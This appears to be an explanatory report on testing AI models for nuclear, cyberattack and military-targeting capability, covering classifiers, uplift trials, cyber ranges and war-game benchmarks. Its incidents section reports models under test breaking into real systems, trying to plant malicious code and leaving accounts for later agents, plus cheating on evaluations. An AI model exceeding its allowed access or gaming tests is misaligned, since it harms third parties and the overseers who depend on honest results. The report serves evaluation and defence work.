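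Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80. Even a much lower rate would matter in real use, where harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. The reported detection rate may also be too high, because Anthropic adjusted the classifier over several rounds of testing and doesn't say whether the final figures come from prompts not used in those adjustments.

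The indicators may have gaps that no test by Anthropic could find. If the reason a question is dangerous is secret, the NNSA presumably couldn't put that question on a list for uncleared staff. The agency could check for such gaps by running its own secret prompts through the classifier and reporting only the percentage caught.

### Results in real use

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier soon raised false alarms on some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic's systems corrected these errors by using a second tool to review flagged conversations in groups, which supplied the missing context.

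The classifier also caught real attempts to get dangerous material out of Claude, but the example Anthropic gives involves its own red team, whose members didn't know the classifier was running. This is a fairer test than the invented prompts because nobody wrote the requests with the classifier in mind, though it doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a careful attacker. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for it. A detection rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations went unnoticed.

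Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy the method. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The Forum now has a group that aims to develop a shared understanding of nuclear threats, tests and safeguards. But the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* names no company that has adopted the classifier, and no other developer appears to have announced using one built with the NNSA. Some may use one without announcing it, as the Forum publishes material on this subject only after experts have reviewed it for information that could help an attacker.

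The partnership may not have lasted. In late February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, O'Brien and Toropin reported for the Associated Press. Agencies had six months to phase it out. The Energy Department said it was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). It isn't publicly known whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude. The order doesn't necessarily prevent officials from testing it for dangers, but the NNSA has to run Claude on government systems to do so.

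### What developers disclose

OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its nuclear tests for o1, a reasoning model from 2024. It used no classified information or restricted data, and said that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's help. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had no refusal training. The final ratings were low risk for 32 conversations and medium for 10. Four were first rated high, but additional experts reviewed those ratings and lowered them all. Because only high ratings triggered a review, the process could correct an overestimate of the danger but not an underestimate.

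OpenAI also gave o1 two multiple-choice tests, one with 222 questions on nuclear engineering and one with 87 questions that required specialist or practical knowledge. OpenAI concluded that, as far as it could test, the released version couldn't meaningfully help with radiological or nuclear weapons. It has since stopped tracking nuclear weapons as a category in its *Preparedness Framework*, and current models are far more capable than o1.

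Google had an outside group test Gemini 2.5. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the group first asked single questions covering the whole path to a weapon, then held longer conversations on the riskiest topics. It found that the answers were accurate but lacked the technical detail needed to act on them. The group assessed only the text of the answers and didn't measure uplift. The published summary is only a few sentences long.

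Anthropic's disclosure is uneven. The contents list of its system card for the Claude 4 models lists about a page on radiological and nuclear risks and about 13 on biology. Its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a nuclear threshold, and the summary of findings under that policy for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons and the model's autonomy. However, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53, does cover radiological and nuclear threats. The company is therefore still formally committed to assessing them, but under a less prominent policy.

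The most detailed public results come from the Amazon and Nemesys Insights study, where Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological part. The 120 participants in that part planned an attack by one person with a budget of $7,500, and experts rated 68 per cent of the model-assisted plans as expert-level. Most of the gain came from better technical content in plans that people wrote with the model from the start.

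Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that testing before release can change a product. But the model may still have the knowledge. This kind of training may mainly teach a model to refuse, so a user who got past the refusals might receive much the same help as before.

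In the study's nuclear domain, 135 participants played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material and move it across a border. Building a weapon was not part of the task. The model gave no meaningful uplift, and the experts put the average chance of success at about 8 per cent. Gupta and colleagues therefore have evidence about one way of getting nuclear material, but not about whether the model could help someone who already had it.

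### Whether material matters more than knowledge

Phillips argued from his student project that if an ordinary student could design a bomb on paper, the government needed stronger safeguards on making and using plutonium. Many people would now apply the same reasoning to AI. Zhang and Henderson suggest that once widely available models can reconstruct nuclear secrets, it may make more sense to control the later steps towards a weapon than to restrict information. On this view, a model's answers matter little because almost nobody can obtain the nuclear material or build the facilities to produce it.

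The strength of this argument depends on the attacker, because the difficulty of obtaining material protects well against a small group that has none but not against a state that already has it. Suppose, for illustration, that a small group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it succeeds, a 1 in 4 chance of turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 4,000, and a model that doubles the second chance raises the total to 1 in 2,000, which is still tiny. For a state that already has the material and starts at 1 in 4, the same model raises the chance to 1 in 2.

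Knowledge may also help people obtain the materials they need. Smuggling takes planning, so Gupta and colleagues tested it, and the Frontier Model Forum is concerned that attackers might use AI to target sites that process nuclear or radiological material. The argument that materials are the barrier is also weaker for radiological weapons, since they need no nuclear explosion and radioactive sources have many civilian uses. The one large published trial found its clearest uplift for radiological weapons.

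A state with a weapons programme, however, has its own physicists and engineers, who may learn nothing new from a model that impresses a chemistry student. Turning a drawing like Phillips's into a weapon still involves solving many practical problems, and a model that is good at engineering and computer simulation could save the programme's staff time even without secret information. Anthropic's former threshold for help to state programmes covered this possibility.

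For small groups seeking a nuclear weapon, the material argument is persuasive, and guarding the material probably does more good than another round of model tests. The argument is much weaker for radiological weapons and for states. The danger from states is also the hardest to measure, because researchers cannot recruit a foreign government's weapons engineers for an uplift trial. Specialists at the NNSA and the national laboratories are best placed to estimate it, but their findings are mostly secret.

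## Testing for cyberattack capability

Cyberattack capability is easier to test realistically than chemical, biological or nuclear weapons capability. Evaluators can build a target out of ordinary software, let the model attack it and see whether it gets in. They don't need a secret answer key, and they can run many copies of a test at once. But models have become too capable for several of these tests within months, and in 2026 some models under test attacked real systems on the internet.

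### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges. A model gets a small program or server with a deliberate weakness, which it must exploit to retrieve hidden text. A computer can check the answer, so evaluators can use many of these challenges. UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

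In 2023 models could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had started completing tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could solve the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, UK AISI reported a 73 per cent success rate on them for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations.

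Evaluators had already begun to look for better tests than puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises puzzles for being unrealistic, being too simple, and leaving out most of the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid.

Finding unknown flaws in real software is harder than solving a puzzle, because nobody has planted a flaw for the model to find. It is also harder to score, because a specialist has to confirm each flaw the model reports and nobody knows how many it missed. Irregular, an outside evaluator, gives models concrete security objectives on real software and hardware, which makes success easier to judge. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier.

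| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Either the labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for models, or there are so few challenges that chance affects the results. The Elite level still leaves room to measure improvement.

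A flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, a program that turns the flaw into some control over the target. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The testers know that every flaw is real, so a low score can't result from bad luck in searching for one. The leading US models averaged about 76 per cent in July 2026. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra had a perfect score by September. ExploitBench therefore can't show whether any later model is better than Astra.

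A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills to plan an attack, move from machine to machine and recover when something fails. UK AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network with a deliberately built route through it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model completed both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system. No earlier model had completed Cooling Tower, and this version succeeded in three of its ten attempts.

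Forecasts of AI cyber capability have also dated quickly. UK AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The tasks would be about 2.8 times as long after a year at the first rate, and about 5.9 times as long at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster projection too.

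### The July 2026 test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model's developer, Moonshot AI, hosted it.

The 41 ExploitBench tasks use recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Models get partial credit for each milestone towards a complete exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent and the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

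The testers then gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (tested by April) | 16 | 0 |
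| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models (July) | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. The assessment describes Kimi K3 as "significantly below" the leading models, which is accurate for July. But in April Kimi K3 would have come second to Claude Mythos Preview, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

The single complete attack may matter more than the average. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent and nobody is watching the network, so that the attacker can keep trying, 22 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000.

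UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the closed US models. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but those safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. This makes the comparison of ability reasonably fair, but less useful for judging which model a criminal would choose. A criminal using the public versions might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable model that refuses.

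CAISI also places models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each task as well as the number solved. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91 per cent of the time. Kimi K3's position is unusually uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' positions are based on a wider range of tasks.

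### The December 2026 test of the Astra models

UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, in consultation with the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It expected the range to stay difficult for some time. Zero Energy imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers left no deliberate way in. They worked through the likely threats, followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design.

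Two models solved the range the first time UK AISI used it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, with the twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though UK AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

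Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds. If it succeeded 78 per cent of the time, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of such a streak. At this price, though, the difference between 78 and 100 per cent matters little in practice to an attacker.

UK AISI was particularly struck that the models got in by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The contrast some reports drew between the five months of building and the five hours of the quickest attack is misleading, because it doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

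Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled, so the results don't describe the public versions. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network.

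Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't download tools. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

The result is good evidence that these models can find their own way through a network with sound standard protections, provided they have a foothold and nobody responds. It doesn't show whether they could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a defended network. In a hypothetical 32-step attack where each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting a security team that would stop it, even a model that never failed a step would finish only 19 per cent of the time. If the chance were 1 per cent per step, it would finish 72 per cent of the time. Zero Energy can't distinguish between these cases because it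 didn't measure detection.

A security team also has to respond in time. If its members read the night's alerts at nine in the morning, an attack that takes just over five hours could finish before anyone sees the first alert.

UK AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. One of the two criteria for that level is a new kind of attack on a hardened target, but it's debatable whether Zero Energy counts as hardened, since nobody was defending it. But the rating doesn't depend on this test alone. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) ties GPT-6 Astra's rating to its discovery of previously unknown flaws, which is relevant to the other criterion, on zero-day exploits.

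The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. The public learned of the result on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI published the model's system card.

### Judging whether a test is realistic

UK AISI acknowledges that its cyber ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so a model's attack can succeed even if it sets off many of them. Adding a full security team to every run would be expensive, but evaluators could record the alerts from each run and ask experienced defenders when they would have stepped in. This would give at least a rough estimate of how often an attack would have succeeded unnoticed.

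UK AISI has found that letting agents use more computation changes both how capable they appear and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time came from tests that allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. Its range tests allow up to 100 million, 40 times as many, so a model that fails under the lower limit may succeed under the higher one.

The same number of tokens costs far more with some models than with others. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token range run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. If the threat model is a gang with $1,000, testers should test every model with a $1,000 budget.

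**Starting access.** In the invented attack on a water company, getting into the office network and crossing to the pump system were separate steps with very different chances of success. A test that starts inside the network measures only the later steps, but it is still useful because attackers can get a foothold in other ways, such as by buying stolen login details. In the next version of Zero Energy, UK AISI plans to test separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

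**The software around the model.** Better scaffolding made GPT-4 Turbo far more successful at exploiting flaws, and the same may be true of newer models. UK AISI thinks it may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune its tests for them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are combining cheap open-weight models with agent programs designed for defensive red-teaming. Evaluators would estimate this threat better by running open-weight models inside the same kind of program.

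A realistic cyber range can still give a false result if the model finds a shortcut that exists only in the test. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model solved a task before counting it as a success.

### When models under test attacked real systems

The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of several such cases. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. So these failures don't require exceptional hacking ability. OpenAI says that Astra, then unreleased, played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

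UK AISI's own incident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access while it compared two ranges, running a challenge 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

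Models took unauthorised actions in 8 per cent of runs overall, but the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort.

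UK AISI identifies several causes. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently and looked for routes that the testers hadn't considered. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so these mistakes don't fully explain the behavior. The testers had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and, according to the legal news service Out-Law, had not "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do online.

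Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but UK AISI's security team didn't notice unusual data leaving the system until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Effective monitoring might have let them do this three days earlier.

The institute has drawn three rules from the incident. Evaluators should give agents internet access only when they can justify it, and should restrict which connections the agents can make. They should monitor each test while it runs, with a system that can block actions outside its scope. They should also assume, when designing tests, that a capable model may exceed its instructions, so that containment doesn't depend on the model behaving well. As part of this, UK AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly described and that a model can solve it by the intended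 route.

As a last check, evaluators could have someone who didn't build the test try to complete it first. This could catch some mistakes in the instructions or setup, which are a recurring problem. A mistake in the instructions contributed to the July incident, and a mistake in the setup gave the Astra models extra access on Zero Energy.

Restricting internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, since human attackers can look up information and download tools. Evaluators could restore some realism by giving agents stored copies of useful websites and software. They probably can't rely on newer models to behave better. In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On 1 October, the institute described security changes it had made to its evaluations and said that more work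 remained.

### Why the same result can help defenders and attackers

A company securing its network and a criminal trying to break into it both need to know where the flaws are. On Zero Energy, the Astra models found ways in that the designers hadn't intended and the expert reviewers hadn't removed. The owner of a real network could use that information to close the gaps. UK AISI's engineers have already used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform.

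Defenders are using AI on a large scale to find and fix software flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI is helping people do this "faster than ever". Big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

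But after a defender finds a flaw, someone still has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker may need only one machine that nobody has updated. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

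A test score can't show which side will benefit more, so evaluators also need evidence from real attacks. In early November, experts hadn't yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. For now, an open-weight model's performance on a weakly defended range like The Last Ones is probably a better guide to these attacks than the Astra models' performance on Zero Energy.

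UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a model with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities could become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. UK AISI warns that the gap may not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Still, defenders may have only a few months to use the strongest closed models before attackers can run something similar without safeguards.

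## Testing for targeting, attack planning and military decision advice

Armies fight most wars with conventional weapons such as shells, missiles and armed drones. To use them, people have to find a target, decide whether to attack it and plan the attack. Generative models can help with all three tasks, so evaluators need to know how much a model would help an enemy or an armed group. An army that wants to use the model needs to know how far it can rely on the model for these tasks.

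### Finding people and guiding drones

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports the most detailed public tests. Anthropic compared four of its own models with two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. It published the results in September, when people were already using the models, so this was a survey of existing abilities rather than a check before release.

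Some tests measured how well models can identify and locate people. In one, models had to link accounts on different platforms that belonged to the same invented person. Claude Mythos Preview did best, taking about 11 minutes on a typical sample of 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. Another model had written the posts, and they sounded artificial, so Anthropic uses the scores to compare models rather than to measure how well they would do on real accounts.

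Anthropic used real data to test how well models can work out where photographs were taken and where people live. Given 6,000 social media photographs and no search tools, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and Kimi K3 one of 385 km. The gap was much smaller for precise locations, which someone planning surveillance or an attack would need. Mythos Preview placed 23.7 per cent of the photographs within 1 km, 1.4 times as many as Kimi K3 (16.7 per cent). In a separate test, Anthropic gave six models a week of posts from each of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users and asked them to find the users' homes. For 135 of the users (8 per cent), at least one model reliably came within 1 km. Most of these users had mentioned a street, a venue or a university building, and Anthropic thinks 23 of the results were mostly luck.

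For the weapons tests, models wrote software to fly a small simulated drone. After each launch, the model received feedback on what had happened and could revise its code. Each trial had 12 launches, or 15 when the task was to drop a payload. The table shows how often the drone hit a vehicle that the testers had marked in its first camera image.

| Target | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
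|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| The same vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys. Dropping a payload on a stationary target was much easier, and even Kimi K3 landed it within five metres on 83 per cent of flights. When the target weaved and the wind gusted, only Opus 5 succeeded with any regularity, on 28 per cent of flights.

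Anthropic regards these results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because they worked without internet access or a human partner. That is reasonable for the software, but a working weapon also needs an airframe, explosives and flight tests. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made some parts of the task easier and others harder.

Andon Labs, working with Anthropic, had 15 models write software for a drone to find and follow a person in an office. It split the job into five tasks and compared each model's software with software its staff had written with help from coding agents. In simulation, Claude Fable 5 matched the staff's software on four tasks in its best run and three on average. On a real drone, its software followed a person more closely than the staff's did. However, it could not fly the drone between rooms, and it once steered into a wall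 that it had misidentified as a doorway.

High scores on written tests are poor evidence of skill in targeting, attack planning or military decision advice. The best of nearly 40 models scored 83.55 per cent on UAVBench, a public test of reasoning about drone scenarios, according to *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026).

There is little public evidence on conventional weapons compared with biology and cyberattack. Biologists have run a laboratory trial with 153 people, and government institutes have tested successive models on the same cyber ranges. NIST included conventional military capabilities in the TRAINS Taskforce's remit in 2024, but most public results come from Anthropic, which sells several of the models it tested. Anthropic didn't measure uplift, and nobody seems to have published a trial that does. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run.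 Programmers with no drone experience could write guidance software for a simulator, with and without a model's help, and the simulator would score the software automatically.

Some evidence points to demand for this help. Anthropic (2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven kinds of misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, none of the cases across the seven kinds involved its most capable models. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point sees no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism, although the US audit office tested chatbots' guardrails in November 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a capability threshold for conventional weapons, so neither company would have had to hold a model back, whatever the model scored on these tests.

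### Planning an operation

Plans are harder to score than drone flights because two good plans can look completely different. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by testing mission analysis, the early stage when a military staff reads the orders and intelligence and defines the problem. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief, and another model marked the briefs against them.

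A critical requirement is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a minor one 2, while specific mistakes deduct 5 or 9 points. For example, a brief with two critical, four important and five minor requirements can score up to 48. If it misses one critical and one important requirement, it scores 34. If it also contains a 9-point mistake, it scores 25 out of 48, or 0.52.

Of the twenty models tested, Muse Spark 1.3 did best, getting 62 per cent of the items right and a weighted score of 0.57. Models included 58 per cent of the points stated outright in a single document, but only 33 per cent of those that a planner would have to infer. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, which are hard for a busy reader to catch because an incomplete brief can still be well written and correct in every sentence. Each brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes, about two of them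 critical.

The scores rank the models but don't show whether any of them is better or worse than a typical planning team, because there were no briefs by human staff to compare with. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its briefs partway through. These cutoffs are reassuring to anyone worried about misuse, but they also mean an army can't depend on the model for planning in a crisis.

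### The tests an army needs before it relies on a model

American forces already use these models widely. The Pentagon's generative AI platform had almost 1.7 million users in July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence system.

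A buyer first needs to know how accurate a model is on the buyer's own tasks. The model's knowledge is the easiest part to test. *SALUTE* (2026) presents a set of questions on military doctrine and defence news. A model adapted for defence beat two general-purpose models in all eight tasks. Each army would need its own version because doctrine and equipment differ. Keeping the questions private would stop developers from training on the answers. Exercises are closer to real use because people operate the tools. DefenseScoop (2025) reported on a US Air Force exercise that tested whether AI tools made targeting and mission re-planning faster and more accurate.

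Information in a war is less complete and less reliable than in a typical test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. It then deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the tactical information, or added false reports from sources that seemed credible. The models' performance fell severely as more information was deleted. An enemy could also plant text to steer a model, such as an instruction hidden in a document that the enemy expects to be captured. WARBENCH doesn't test for this, so a buyer would need to test for it separately.

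Performance also collapsed when Li and colleagues compressed the models by storing each weight in only four bits, which lets a model fit on a small computer in a vehicle or drone. If an army tests the full model in a data centre but installs a compressed copy in the field, the test results do not show how well the installed copy performs.

Li and colleagues measured compliance with the law of war by counting how often a model's recommendation was lawful and, separately, how often the model named the legal limits that applied. Both measurements are needed because a model might mention that a hospital is protected and then recommend striking it anyway, or avoid the hospital only because another target was more useful. Small models designed for field equipment made unlawful recommendations in nearly 70 per cent of cases, while the leading closed models mostly complied. Asking models to reason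 step by step reduced violations.

The comparison between open and closed models may overstate how well the closed ones performed. All the scenarios were historical, so a model could do well by recognising the conflict. Li and colleagues screened every model for this, but they could run their more rigorous check only on open models because it requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what models choose to attack over the course of a conflict. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) played countries in 90 simulations set in three regions. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall gave each attack a simulated value for civilian casualties, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.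 A test with only one decision would have missed that rise. The models are old, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. But the nearly fourfold difference between models of the same period is a good reason to run a test like this before choosing a supplier.

### US defence rules on testing

The US Defense Department has strict testing rules for weapons, but they don't fit generative AI very well. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and a review by senior officials before some of them go into development or service. The directive generally doesn't apply to a chatbot that suggests targets to an officer, because the chatbot is not itself a weapon. MIL-STD-882, the department's general safety standard, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest to an acceptable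 level. It works best when engineers can list the hazards in advance, which is difficult for a program that answers any question.

Outside experts think this leaves a serious gap. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues that the department's main problem in adopting AI is a lack of proper evaluation. It points out that no military would field a fighter jet without flight tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the department has a strong testing culture but still depends on pilot programmes and vendor-led tests. It recommends that the department run its own tests on specific missions, repeat them after purchase and measure how well people and models work together.

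Scale AI is an example of the vendor problem. It employs three of the four people who created MA-Bench, and Drinkall lists it as a contractor on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models for planning and wargaming. An army would normally want someone other than a supplier to write its tests, though MA-Bench may well be a good test, and its creators published the data so that others can check it.

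Public information suggests that the rules changed little in 2026. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work in August after months of security testing. Such testing can show that a tool protects data, but it is weak evidence that the tool gives sound advice. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, connects the department's October guidance on buying AI to President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", but a model could meet both criteria and still select the wrong building as a target.

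A bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting about commercial models already in military use and create voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill was still a proposal in October, and its reporting requirements are not a standard that a model has to pass.

### Behaviour in a simulated crisis

Researchers have mostly tested crisis behaviour with war games in which models play the leaders. In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models play eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tried three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly,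 and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, was the most aggressive. No army would choose these models today, but later researchers have reused the design.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used it to test whether simple changes could make a model escalate less. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model, because it had little safety training and they expected it to be difficult to restrain. They ran the neutral scenario ten times for each change.

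| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Asking the model to weigh its goals against the risks before acting | 28% |
| Making answers less random (temperature cut from 1 to 0.01) | 48% |
| Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting | 57% |

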